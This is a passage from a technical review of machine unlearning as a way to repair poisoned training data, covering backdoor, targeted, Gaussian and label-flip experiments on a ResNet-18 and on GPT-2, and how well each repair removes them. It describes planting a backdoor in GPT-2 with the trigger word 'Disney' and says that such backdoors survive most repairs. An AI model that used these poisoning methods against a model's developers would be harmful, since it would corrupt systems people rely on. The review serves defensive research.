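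They planted a backdoor in GPT-2, triggered by the word "Disney", by mislabeling all 355 training reviews that contain the word. They measured how the model classified the 58 test reviews that contain it. None of the six methods they tried removed the backdoor. Gradient ascent, which had helped somewhat on the ResNet-18, did not help here. They did not test SCRUB or Selective Synaptic Dampening on GPT-2, so their conclusion that SCRUB fails on targeted attacks is based only on the image model.

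Retraining the last layers left GPT-2 with 0% accuracy on the test reviews and an attack success rate of 100%. The model had to write its verdict as text in this experiment, and Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that resetting the last layers destroyed its ability to write. If so, the 100% may reflect a broken model and is little evidence of whether the backdoor survived.

### Gaussian poisoning

The fourth attack does no damage. Pawelczyk and colleagues invented it to detect whether a model still carries traces of particular training examples. It works as follows:

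1. Pick the pictures to poison. To each clean picture x, add its own random noise vector n, with one independent normal draw of mean 0 and variance s² for every pixel value. Keep the label and store n.
2. Train the model on the noisy pictures together with the rest of the data.
3. For each poisoned picture, compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the clean picture x. It records how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly.
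4. Calculate how far g and the stored noise point in the same or opposite directions.

The score for one picture is

I = (g · n) / (s‖g‖)

where g · n = g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + … over all pixel values and ‖g‖ is the length of g.

Suppose that the model has never been trained on the noise. Then g doesn't depend on n, and we can treat it as fixed. Each term gᵢnᵢ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance s²gᵢ². The terms are independent, so their variances add up to s²‖g‖². Dividing the sum by s‖g‖ gives a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1, whatever the model or picture. The same must hold after the poisoned pictures are removed exactly, because a model retrained without them has not been trained on the noise either.

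A model trained on the noise has learned to give x + n a low loss, so moving from x in the direction of n tends to lower the loss, which makes g · n negative on average. In one example with 750 poisoned pictures, the average score before unlearning was −0.346. With new noise that the model had not trained on, it was 0.013. An average of 750 independent standard normal scores has a standard error of about 0.037, so −0.346 is more than nine standard errors from zero and 0.013 is less than one. After unlearning with noisy gradient descent, the average was still −0.234.

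The ordinary membership inference test in these experiments applies one loss threshold to every picture, a weakness that Hayes and colleagues avoided with their per-picture test. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the ordinary test caught barely more than 1% of the training pictures even before unlearning. Because it could not detect the data then, its failure to detect the data afterward is no evidence of removal. An auditor who relied on this test would have passed nearly all the methods.

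The per-picture test took thousands of extra models, whereas the Gaussian test needs only one training run because the distribution of scores after perfect removal is known in advance. However, the auditor has to add the noise before training, so the test can evaluate an unlearning method but can't check whether a company has deleted a photograph that was in the data without added noise.

The next table gives results for the ResNet-18 with 750 noisy pictures. The last column is the share of these pictures that the test identified at a 1% false alarm rate, so perfect removal would give 1%.

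| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Pictures identified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | n/a | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 90.2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Retraining the last three layers | 88.8 | 2.6 |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0 | 2.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1 | 1.8 |
| Noisy gradient descent | 87.3 | 1.5 |
| Full retraining | 89.9 | 1.0 |

Noisy gradient descent removed about 70% of the excess over chance, but the resulting model was 2.6 points less accurate than a retrained one. Plain fine-tuning, which worked best against indiscriminate poisoning, had no measurable effect.

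On GPT-2, Pawelczyk and colleagues added the noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, and allowed false alarms in 10% of cases. With 2.5% of the reviews poisoned, noisy gradient descent cut the share identified from 14.3% to 11%, but accuracy was 81.4%, about seven points lower than with retraining. With 1.5% poisoned, it did not help. Pawelczyk and colleagues credit SCRUB with some success here, but in the 1.5% case the share fell only from 11.9% to 11.7%, a difference of less than one review out of 375. In the 2.5% case, SCRUB cut the share to 13% but lost a similar amount of accuracy to noisy gradient descent.

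For a developer who wants to correct a model, these failures matter less than those on the other attacks. The noise doesn't make the model err, so there is no lost accuracy to restore. The Gaussian test measures closeness to the privacy standard. The signal is also faint for any single picture. At a rate of 2.8%, the auditor identifies about 21 of the 750 pictures, when chance alone would give seven or eight.

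### Why fine-tuning leaves the poison in place

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on linear models. A linear model has a single best solution for any dataset, so one can calculate exactly which solution unlearning should reach.

One possible explanation is that poisoned examples may move the model further than ordinary examples do, so a method with a tenth of the training budget can't move it all the way back. To test this, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to the features that a ResNet-18 computes from CIFAR-10 pictures. They then compared the parameters with and without 384 poisoned pictures, and with and without 384 random clean ones. Both indiscriminate and targeted poisons moved the parameters much further than the clean pictures did. In a separate linear regression on artificial data, they had to remove 3,200 clean examples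 to match the shift caused by 1,000 poisoned ones.

The other explanation is direction. In linear regression the model predicts θ · x, and for a squared loss the gradient on an example is

∇ℓ(θ) = 2(θ · x − y)x

This is a multiple of x, so a training step on a clean example can only move θ along that example. Now suppose the poison has added a vector v to the parameters, and v is at right angles to every clean example, so that v · x = 0. Then

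(θ + v) · x = θ · x

Predictions, losses and gradients on the clean examples are the same with or without v, so fine-tuning on those examples cannot remove v, however long it runs. Only an update that uses the poisoned examples can remove it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues checked this on 10,000 artificial examples with 1,000 coordinates each, of which only the first 50 were informative. They poisoned the data and computed the direction from the poisoned solution back to the correct one. The gradients of the clean examples were almost at right angles to that direction.

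If v doesn't change any prediction on clean inputs, it can't lower accuracy on them. It can do harm only on inputs that have a component along v, such as pictures with a trigger. Orthogonality therefore explains well why a backdoor or a targeted attack might survive fine-tuning, but it explains poorly why an indiscriminate attack would, because that kind of attack lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Yet Pawelczyk and colleagues used indiscriminate poisons to test the idea on the linear model. In the ResNet-18, fine-tuning on clean data recovered most of the accuracy lost to the indiscriminate attack.

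A regression model in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) suggests a related effect in ordinary training on mixed data. The poisoned examples pair a task and a trigger with an unwanted trait, while the clean examples show similar tasks with neither. The clean examples teach the model not to associate the trait with the task, so it attributes the trait to the trigger instead. Adding clean data strengthens the trigger's effect, up to a limit of 1/(1 + c/n), where n is the number of poisoned examples and c is a constant. A developer who has removed all the poisoned data is in a different situation, but in both cases examples without the trigger don't contradict the link between the trigger and the trait.

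It is unclear how well either explanation applies to deep networks. Their gradients depend on features that change during training, so the gradients of clean examples are not confined to a fixed set of directions. Distances are also harder to interpret, because two models retrained on the same data can have very different parameters. Sepahvand and colleagues partly avoided this problem by matching up equivalent neurons in two models and then measuring the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along a straight line between the models' parameters. Forget sets with more influence had a higher barrier between the original and retrained models and took more fine-tuning to unlearn, which fits the distance explanation. After fine-tuning, however, the barrier to a retrained model was about as low as the barrier between two retrained models. These experiments used ordinary images, not poisons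 designed to resist removal.

Hoang and colleagues' method, Projected-Gradient Unlearning, takes steps on the forget set but first subtracts the part of each step that lies in the main directions used by the retain set. This lets the model forget without disturbing the rest of its knowledge, and would be ideal if the effects of bad data were always orthogonal to clean data. For wrong labels, however, they had to relax the projection in the last layer, because unlearning that a cat is a "dog" is closely tied to learning what cats look like. This is some evidence that, at least for mislabeled data, much of the necessary correction lies in directions that clean examples also affect.

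### Label flips and visible patches

Other researchers have had better results with simpler corruption. Hoang and colleagues swapped labels between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and gave their method all the mislabeled pictures, but not the correct labels or the rest of the training data. The method makes each wrong label less probable and rewards the model for confidently predicting another class. With 5,000 wrong labels, it raised accuracy from 86.07% to 87.95%, recovering half of the loss relative to training on clean data only, which gave 89.81%. With 25,000 wrong labels, half of the training set, it raised accuracy from 45.36% to 83.12%, recovering 91% of the loss relative to clean training, which gave 86.86%.

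*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025), a test platform with 23 unlearning methods, provides a broader comparison. It also assumes that the developer has identified all the bad data. Its backdoor closely resembles the one in the running example, but uses 5,000 poisoned pictures instead of 500. Most methods produced models with a low attack success rate and high accuracy on normal pictures. For comparison, a retrained model still classified about 10% of patched test pictures as airplanes, because a tenth of them were airplanes.

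Five methods failed on this backdoor. L-CODEC made the model classify everything as an airplane. The other four were entries in the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, where the aim was to match a retrained model for privacy. One of these, FCS, kept the model accurate but left an attack success rate of 35%.

The methods ranked differently on flipped labels than on the backdoor. Li and colleagues measured test accuracy and the share of flipped pictures that the model still labeled wrongly. With 2,500 flips, SCRUB and four other methods did well on both measures, among them FCS and another competition entry that had failed on the backdoor. Several more, including Projected-Gradient Unlearning and ℓ1-sparsity (a form of fine-tuning that pushes many parameters toward zero), restored test accuracy but still reproduced the wrong labels on the flipped pictures. With 5,000 flips, ℓ1-sparsity gave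 the best balance between the two measures. Projected-Gradient Unlearning lost test accuracy, although Hoang and colleagues had reported good results for it at the same number of flips. The two studies used different networks, and Li and colleagues ran each method with its published settings, which may not suit a new network.

SCRUB thus removes the effects of a patch and of flipped labels in one study but fails against targeted poisons in the other. The attacks are a more likely cause of this difference than the amount of computation. A patch with a wrong label teaches the model one simple rule, which is visible in every poisoned picture. Gradient matching spreads its effect over hundreds of correctly labeled pictures, and the result is visible only on a single test picture. Pawelczyk and colleagues also attribute others' better results with Selective Synaptic Dampening to less adversarial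 attacks. Computation is an unlikely cause because SCRUB took about 3% of the time of retraining in a deletion test on the same platform, well under the limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues set.

### Failure compared with retraining

In the title of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper, "fails" means that a method doesn't match a retrained model. This is a fair standard when all the poison is known, but it doesn't distinguish between very different outcomes. A method that raises a model's accuracy from 69.62% to 86.69% fails by this standard, and so does one that reduces a model to random guessing. The first method would still be useful to a developer who can't afford to retrain.

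A partial repair is less useful against a backdoor, because an attacker whose success rate falls from 100% to 40% can try several times. *Position* argues that poisoning tests are valuable because they examine behavior. A model can stop reproducing a deleted example and still act on what it learned from it. Tests with backdoor, targeted and indiscriminate attacks do examine behavior, since the model still makes errors if unlearning fails. This applies less to Gaussian poisoning, which leaves behavior on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

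The compute limit explains some of the failures. Noisy gradient descent was still improving on Gaussian poisons when it reached the limit. The test identified 2% of the pictures after six epochs, 1.7% after eight and 1.5% after ten. Plain fine-tuning was also still gaining accuracy on the indiscriminate attack. But retraining the last layers had stopped improving results on Gaussian poisons by the sixth epoch, so more time would probably not have helped.

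Sepahvand and colleagues reused the Gaussian test and got a better result for plain fine-tuning. They allowed 25 epochs of it after 150 of training, about 17% of the original computation, and counted how many it took to come within 5% of a retrained model's score. Fine-tuning reached that margin, but took longer on forget sets with more influence. They also tuned the learning rate and used weaker noise, with a variance of 0.062 instead of 0.32, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the extra epochs. Still, their result suggests that fine-tuning failed completely in the earlier experiment partly because of the settings used there.

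The collapse of gradient ascent may also be avoidable. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a paper on poisoned text summarization models, uses a learning rate ten times smaller than in fine-tuning and at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, it checks the quality of summaries on 500 clean documents and restores the previous version of the model if quality has fallen below 95% of the original. ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with a reference summary, fell by less than 0.006. This check protects the model from collapse but doesn't measure whether the poison is gone. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments, gradient ascent reduced the targeted attack only when it also seriously damaged accuracy, so a strict stopping rule would have ended those runs early.

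Pawelczyk and colleagues' two models, a ResNet-18 image classifier and a 355-million-parameter language model, are both small. A developer who had found all the poisoned data could retrain the ResNet-18, and results from either model are not good evidence about models that are too expensive to retrain. Larger models might be easier to repair because they start with more general knowledge, or harder because they have more room to store the effects of the poison separately.

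## Experiments in which only part of the bad data is known

Pawelczyk and colleagues gave each method every poisoned example, which few developers could do. In a harder test, Goel and colleagues (2024) planted bad data in three image datasets, gave each repair method only a fraction α of it, and measured corrected accuracy on new images. They raised α from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1 and averaged results over three random seeds.

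### Three collections and two kinds of corruption

The first corruption is the white patch from the running example. It covers about three of a picture's 1,024 pixels (0.3%), and every patched picture gets the label of the collection's first class. Goel and colleagues patched 1% of the training data, or 500 pictures each in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The second corruption is interclass confusion, between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 and between maples and oaks in CIFAR-100. It corrupts 10% of CIFAR-10 but only 1% of CIFAR-100, whose classes are a tenth the size of CIFAR-10's. Goel and colleagues needed the larger share on CIFAR-10 to see a clear effect. They consider this a weaker attack than the patch because it changes only labels.

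The third collection, PCam, consists of microscope images of lymph node tissue. The model classifies each image by whether it shows metastatic cancer. Goel and colleagues tested only the patch on this collection.

The experiments compared full retraining without the forget set, fine-tuning on the retain set, SCRUB, distillation from a "bad teacher" and Selective Synaptic Dampening. Fine-tuning, SCRUB and the bad teacher each ran for 1,000 training steps, a quarter of the original training on CIFAR-10 and a sixth on CIFAR-100. Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed only a tenth, so too little computation is a less likely reason for failure here.

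### Where the confusion test comes from

The same group had designed the interclass confusion test for another purpose, to catch methods that only appear to delete data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, objected to the usual evaluations, which deleted random examples or a whole class and often compared the result with a retrained model. They proved that two simple networks can be arbitrarily close in their parameters and test error even though one is much easier to fool with small changes to the input. Their alternative was to plant an effect that is easy to measure and that only the forget set can cause:

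1. Swap the labels of n/2 training pictures from each of two classes, and train the model.
2. Give all n mislabeled pictures to the unlearning method.
3. Count how often the repaired model mistakes one class for the other, both on the mislabeled pictures and on new ones.

Errors on the mislabeled pictures show what the model has memorized, and errors on new pictures show what it has generalized. For comparison, the researchers gave random wrong labels to n random pictures, to separate the effect of confusing two particular classes from the effect of wrong labels in general.

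In this original form, only the forget set contains examples that cause the confusion, so a repaired model that still confuses the classes must have kept something from that set. This inference fails when α is below 1, because the retain set also contains such examples. A high error may then mean that the method didn't remove the effect of the known examples, or that the model relearned the confusion from the unknown ones.

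### Distillation from a bad teacher

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, use two teachers. The competent teacher is the trained model itself, and the incompetent one is a network with random parameters and no training. The student starts as a copy of the trained model. For each picture x it minimizes

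(1 − u) · KL(T_good(x) ‖ S(x)) + u · KL(T_bad(x) ‖ S(x))

where S(x), T_good(x) and T_bad(x) are the class probabilities from the student and the two teachers, and u is 1 if the picture is in the forget set and 0 otherwise. The student therefore copies the untrained network on the forget set and the original model on everything else.

The method was meant for privacy, so Chundawat and colleagues wanted near-random outputs on the deleted data, not consistently wrong ones. In one test, they made a ResNet-18 forget rockets, a subclass of vehicles. Accuracy on rockets fell from 82% to 2%, close to a retrained model's 3%, while accuracy on the other pictures fell by less than a percentage point.

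Neither teacher is much help to the developer with the patched pictures. The untrained network can't supply the correct classes. The competent teacher is the poisoned model, which classifies the 450 undiscovered patched pictures as airplanes, and the student learns to do the same.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks selected parameters without further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023, *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*) designed it to remove what is specific to the forget set and leave general knowledge mostly intact.

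The method first measures the importance of each parameter θᵢ on the forget set:

I_f,i = average over the forget set of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θᵢ)²

Here p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the label y of picture x. The importance is high if a small change in θᵢ would change this probability a lot. These values form the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how sensitive a model is to its parameters. The method computes I_D,i in the same way over all the training data.

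It then compares the two. With a selection threshold τ and a dampening constant κ, the rule is:

- If I_f,i > τ · I_D,i, replace θᵢ with βᵢθᵢ, where βᵢ = min(κ · I_D,i / I_f,i, 1).
- Otherwise, leave θᵢ unchanged.

Suppose both τ and κ are 10. The table shows three invented parameters:

| Parameter | Old value | I_f | I_D | Ratio I_f / I_D | β | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds mainly to the patch | 0.60 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 80 | 0.125 | 0.075 |
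| Responds to bright corners | −0.40 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Responds to edges | 0.50 | 0.030 | 0.020 | 1.5 | none | 0.50 |

The first parameter loses most of its value. The second loses half, even though it has some use for ordinary pictures, so the repair can lower retain accuracy. The method leaves the third unchanged because it matters about as much for ordinary pictures as for patched ones.

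Foster and colleagues considered setting every selected parameter to zero, but this would treat a parameter just over the threshold the same as one far above it. Capping β at 1 prevents the method from enlarging a parameter. They measure importance on all the training data, not just the retain set, so they can compute I_D once and then discard the data. Including the forget set in this measurement makes little difference when the forget set is small.

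SSD never trains on the retain set, so the model can't relearn the patch from the 450 remaining pictures. This is an advantage for a developer who hasn't found all the bad data, although SSD's designers did not aim for it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

SSD removed the backdoor at α = 0.1, when it was given only 50 of the 500 patched pictures. Retraining had no effect on the backdoor below α = 0.8, the point at which 100 patched pictures remain in the retain set. Goel and colleagues found similar trends in an attack with only 100 patched pictures, so 100 are evidently enough for the model to learn the rule. The threshold of 0.8 is therefore unlikely to hold for attacks of other sizes. If 100 pictures are enough, a developer facing 5,000 patched pictures would have to find more than 98% of them before retraining helped.

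On interclass confusion, retraining improved steadily as α rose. Counting labels helps explain the difference. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of cats, and after the swap 2,500 of them have the label "dog". If the developer deletes a fraction α of the wrong labels, the share of the remaining cat pictures with a wrong label is

(1 − α) / (2 − α)

This share falls from 50% with no deletions to 33% at α = 0.5 and 17% at α = 0.8, so each deletion shifts the balance slightly toward the correct label. But the patched pictures all have the label "airplane", so however many the developer deletes, there are none with a different label to counter the rest. Schoepf and colleagues also found that retraining fails more suddenly when the corruption is more regular.

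SCRUB did better than fine-tuning on the backdoor and worse on confusion. It removed the backdoor only at high α and with particular settings. The bad teacher did poorly on both corruptions. On confusion, SSD did no better than the unrepaired model at any value of α.

The next table gives the change in retain accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the values of α, and each method's average running time.

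| Method | Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | Backdoor, CIFAR-100 | Confusion, CIFAR-10 | Confusion, CIFAR-100 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.75 | +0.23 | +0.44 | −0.01 | 49.9 |
| Fine-tuning | +0.97 | +0.40 | +0.79 | +0.31 | 10.5 |
| Bad teacher | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.04 | 33.2 |
| SCRUB | +0.69 | +0.09 | −3.27 | −0.06 | 16.9 |
| SSD | −8.94 | −3.25 | −1.63 | −5.43 | 1.8 |

SSD was by far the fastest method, but repairing the backdoor with it cut accuracy on unpatched CIFAR-10 pictures from 90.5% to 81.6%. *Potion* (2024), which builds a later method on SSD, calls this severe degradation. On the confusion task, SSD lowered retain accuracy without any benefit.

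The loss of 8.94 points also depends on how Goel and colleagues chose the settings. At each α, they tried 50 combinations of SSD's threshold and dampening constant and chose one using the score that weights validation accuracy and changed predictions equally. At α = 0.5, a few combinations removed the backdoor and kept accuracy among the highest that SSD achieved, but most of the high-accuracy combinations left much of the backdoor in place. A developer who can't make patched test pictures would find it hard to tell which combinations had removed the backdoor.

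Newatia and colleagues write that existing methods degrade rapidly when α is below 0.8. This fairly describes retraining on a backdoor, but it is too broad for the whole benchmark. SSD removed the same backdoor at α = 0.1, and retraining on confused classes got worse only gradually as α fell.

With random mislabels, accuracy also rises gradually as the share of known errors grows. *Forget or Fine-tune?* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20%, 50% or 80% symmetric noise, in which the forget set held between 25% and 100% of the wrong labels. It tested fine-tuning and two methods, SalUn and MUNBa, that combine updates on the forget and retain sets. Accuracy rose with each increase in that share, and even partial repairs gave substantial gains. The paper's introduction extends this finding to instance-dependent noise, but the experiment used only symmetric noise.

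### Medical images with two classes

On PCam, retraining, fine-tuning and the bad teacher again did poorly until the developer knew most of the patched images, and SSD again worked at low α. SCRUB was the exception, doing well even when much of the bad data was unknown.

Goel and colleagues had expected this because, with only two classes, pushing the model away from the wrong label moves it toward the correct one.

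SCRUB's result is more impressive given the order of its steps. It pushes the model away from the old outputs only during the first 200 of its 1,000 steps, then trains only on the retain set, which still contains the undiscovered patched images. This later training evidently did not restore the backdoor. However, SCRUB's advantage comes from the number of classes, so its success on PCam, which has two, is no reason to expect the same on a classifier with ten.

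### Why dampening works on one corruption and not the other

Goel and colleagues suggest that a backdoor depends on a few parameters that matter little for anything else, while confusion between two classes is spread over many parameters. To check this, they plotted the importance ratio of every parameter. A few outliers had ratios as high as about 800 for the backdoor, so a threshold can single out parameters linked to it. There were no comparable outliers for confusion, where every ratio was below 200. The explanation fits earlier defenses that removed backdoors by pruning a small part of the network.

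The ratios agree with the hypothesis but don't test it directly. A high ratio means that a parameter matters much more for the patched pictures than for others, but it doesn't prove that the parameter links the patch to "airplane". One could test this by dampening only the outliers and checking whether the backdoor disappears. The loss of almost nine points on unpatched pictures suggests that SSD, with the settings chosen, also shrank many parameters the model needs for ordinary recognition.

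The two corruptions also differ in size on CIFAR-10, where ten times as many pictures have swapped labels as have patches. A corruption shared by more of the training data raises I_D more and lowers the ratio further. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SSD also fails on CIFAR-100, where both corruptions affect 1% of the data.

An argument in Goel and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests another explanation, which is that an unlearning method may need to be able to learn. Suppose a model has to separate two classes and half the labels in each are swapped. The labels then contain no information about the difference, so the model does little better than chance on new pictures. Deleting the swapped labels leaves enough correct data to learn the difference, but a method has to train on that data to benefit. SSD can't do this because it only shrinks parameters.

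With the backdoor, by contrast, the model only has to stop responding to the patch, because it has already learned what trucks look like from thousands of ordinary pictures. Both explanations predict that SSD will succeed on the backdoor and fail on confusion, so we can't tell from the plots of importance ratios which is right. If the second explanation is right, dampening would fail on confused classes even if the responsible parameters were located perfectly.

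### The assumption of a random sample

In all of these benchmark experiments, the forget set is a random sample of the bad data. Goel and colleagues justify this by supposing that the developer inspects the data at random. Then α is, on average, the share of the collection that the developer has checked, so reaching α = 0.8 means checking 40,000 of the 50,000 pictures. A developer who can check that many can probably check the other 10,000 too.

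The random-sample assumption is most realistic at low α. Developers who reach a high α will usually have used detection software or followed up a tip about a particular source, and neither gives a random sample.

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compare detection programs that rank examples by how strongly a trained classifier disagrees with their labels. The best measure of disagreement in most of their tests was the logit margin:

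margin = (highest score of any other class) − (score of the labeled class)

The scores are the model's outputs before they are converted into probabilities, and the best method calculated them from probabilities averaged over the whole training run. A positive margin means the model scores another class higher than the labeled one.

This kind of ranking puts the clearest errors first. A sharp picture of a cat labeled "truck" will usually have a large margin, while a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog will have a small one, even if its label is wrong. *Class-wise Autoencoders Measure Classification Difficulty And Detect Label Mistakes* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a different kind of score: randomly chosen mislabels almost always stood out, while mislabels near the boundary between two classes registered less strongly on average. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing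 machine learning models* (2024) also found a difference between uniformly random errors and errors from imperfect labeling rules.

Finding the easy cases first could make a repair work better or worse than the benchmark suggests. The most obvious errors may do the most damage, so removing them could help more than removing a random sample of the same size. But the remaining errors would be concentrated near the boundary between the classes, where correct labels matter most. The confusion test would be difficult for a detector of this kind because half of the cats are labeled "dog", so the training labels don't strongly favor the correct label over the wrong one.

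A program that flags strong disagreement with the label may put pictures containing a backdoor trigger near the bottom of its list. The trigger is such a simple cue that models usually learn poisoned examples more easily than clean ones, so these pictures tend to have a low loss. Looking for unusually low loss works better, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) points out that some clean examples have a similarly low loss, so no fixed threshold separates the two groups exactly.

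An attacker can also influence which examples the developer finds. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering poisoned data, describes the central difficulty as that attackers can optimize away the features a detector relies on. If an attacker uses several triggers and the detector recognizes only one, the forget set contains no examples of the others. It would then give a method like SSD no information about which parameters to dampen for those triggers, even if α were high.

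In a camouflaged attack, deleting only part of the bad data causes the harm. *Hidden Poison* describes an attacker who plants poisoned examples together with others that mask their effect. The attacker then asks the developer to delete the masking examples, which activates the attack even if the developer retrains from scratch.

### Clean data in the forget set

The benchmark also assumes that every example in the forget set is bad, but detectors flag some clean examples as well as missing some bad ones. Pickler and colleagues compare detectors by letting each one flag as many examples as there are wrong labels, then measuring the share of wrong labels it misses, which is 1 − α. Under this rule, a detector flags one clean example for every wrong label it misses. If 500 labels are wrong and the detector finds 400 of them, it also flags 100 clean examples.

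The effect of wrongly flagged pictures depends on the repair method. Retraining loses 100 good pictures out of 50,000, which should have little effect. SCRUB and gradient ascent push the model away from 100 correct labels. For SSD, the clean pictures dilute the forget set, so parameters linked to the patch stand out less, and parameters needed for ordinary pictures become more likely to cross the threshold. Goel and colleagues leave wrongly flagged data to future work, and *Forget or Fine-tune?* also tests only missed errors.

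### Forget sets that are not random samples

*Delta-Influence* (2024) comes closest to testing non-random discovery. It runs five unlearning algorithms on forget sets produced by real detectors. This is closer to what a developer would do, but it tests the detector and the repair together. If a backdoor survives, the detector may have found too few poisoned examples, found unrepresentative ones, or flagged too much clean data. Separating these causes would require forget sets of the same size and purity, some drawn at random and others taken from the top of a detector's ranking.

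*Forget or Fine-tune?* tests unlearning on Food-101N, a naturally mislabeled dataset of about 310,000 food pictures in 101 classes. An estimated 20% of the labels are wrong, and the forget set is the list of suspected errors that comes with the dataset. Retraining without these pictures raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2%. Random labeling reached 73.1% in about a tenth of the time.

The list may contain many clean pictures. With the same settings, retraining took 422 minutes and the original training took 703, which suggests that the list covers about 40% of the collection, twice the estimated number of errors. If so, the repairs helped even though roughly half of the flagged pictures had correct labels. But running time is only a rough guide to the length of the list, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run.

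## Using the known bad examples to find the rest

A developer who has found 50 of the 500 patched pictures could use them to search for the other 450, delete whatever the search finds, and retrain. In the benchmark, retraining began to remove the backdoor once the forget set held about 80% of the patched pictures, so the developer would need to find about 350 of those 450.

### How hard the search can be

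Goel and colleagues treat the search as a classification problem, in which the developer uses the known examples to learn a rule that separates bad pictures from good ones. The difficulty depends on the number of known bad examples, the dimension of the data (how many numbers describe each example) and the complexity of the rule. They argue that the search may be impossible when the known set is small and the attacker has hidden the manipulation well. They cite their own poisoning experiments, where each picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three color values each). They count 500 known bad pictures in these experiments, but that is the total number of bad pictures, and the developer knows only 50 of them at α = 0.1.

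They cite a lower bound from learning theory. Bounds of this kind use the VC dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can sort into good and bad in every possible way. Suppose the VC dimension is d and the developer has m labeled examples, with m no larger than d/2. The argument is then:

1. Take 2m inputs that the rules can sort in every way, and flip a coin for each to decide whether it is bad.
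2. The developer's m examples cover at most half of these inputs.
3. The known labels carry no information about the other inputs, so any method gets half of those wrong on average. Its average error over all 2m inputs is at least 1/4.
4. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, an average of 1/4 is possible only if the error reaches 1/8 at least one time in seven.

So for every search method, there is some dataset on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of misjudging an eighth of the inputs. Rules that compare a weighted sum of 3,072 numbers with a threshold have a VC dimension of 3,073, so the bound applies to them when there are 1,536 or fewer labeled pictures.

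The argument's first step assumes that the bad inputs follow no pattern, but a white patch is a very simple pattern. There are about 180 million ways to choose three pixels out of 1,024, so the family of rules that look for a three-pixel patch has a VC dimension of at most 27. Fifty examples are plenty to identify the right pixels, because if an unrelated pixel is white in one picture out of ten, the chance that it is white in all 50 patched pictures is 1 in 10⁵⁰. A developer who found the 50 by inspecting 5,000 pictures also has 4,950 verified good ones, which is more labeled data than the bound allows, even for weighted sums.

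The worst case is therefore a poor guide to the white patch and is more relevant to an attacker who spreads a faint pattern over the whole picture. Random mislabels have no common pattern, so the known ones are little help in finding the others. A developer can instead look for them by comparing each label with a model's prediction.

### Searching for wrong labels

Confident learning, a standard method for finding label errors, makes this comparison without using any known bad examples. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe the following procedure:

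1. Split the data into four parts. For each part, train a model on the other three and record the class probabilities it gives to the pictures in that part.
2. For each class, compute a threshold, which is the average probability that the pictures with that label receive for that class.
3. For each picture, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The one with the highest probability is the likely true class.
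4. Flag the picture if this class differs from its label. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the picture alone.

Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise. In the table, precision is the share of flagged labels that were wrong. The ranges cover both noise spread over many pairs of classes and noise concentrated in a few.

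| Wrong labels in the data | Precision | Wrong labels found | Test accuracy, no cleaning | Test accuracy after deleting and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67–70% | 86–88% | 78% | 91% |
| 40% | 77–78% | 84–91% | 57–60% | 87% |

Extending the forget set and retraining works well for this kind of corruption, though some of the gain may come from co-teaching, a noise-resistant training method that Northcutt and colleagues also used. But when 70% of the labels were wrong, accuracy rose only from about 27% to between 32% and 42%.

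The method assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The proof that it can find errors exactly also requires each label to be more common in its own class than in any other. Interclass confusion breaks this condition, because half the dogs and half the cats are labeled "dog".

Results on natural errors are weaker. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged ImageNet pictures by hand, 58% had some problem, but that figure includes pictures that show several objects or come from overlapping classes. On the scanned pages of RVL-CDIP, Larson and Leach measured precision between 39.7% and 57.1%, and the method found only 10.5% to 22.8% of the wrong labels. Even at 22.8%, about 32,000 wrong labels would remain.

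A developer can use the known bad examples to estimate what share of the rest a detector finds. If they are a random sample and the detector flags 44 of 50, it probably finds between 76% and 94% of the rest. It would probably flag almost none of the examples with the white patch, because models that have learned the patch predict the same wrong label that those examples carry.

### Influence functions

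Another approach starts from a model's error and looks for the training examples that caused it. An influence function estimates how the parameters θ would change if the developer removed one training example z:

θ₋z ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)

Here n is the number of training examples and ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples should sum to zero. Removing z upsets this balance, and multiplying by H⁻¹ gives the parameter change that restores it.

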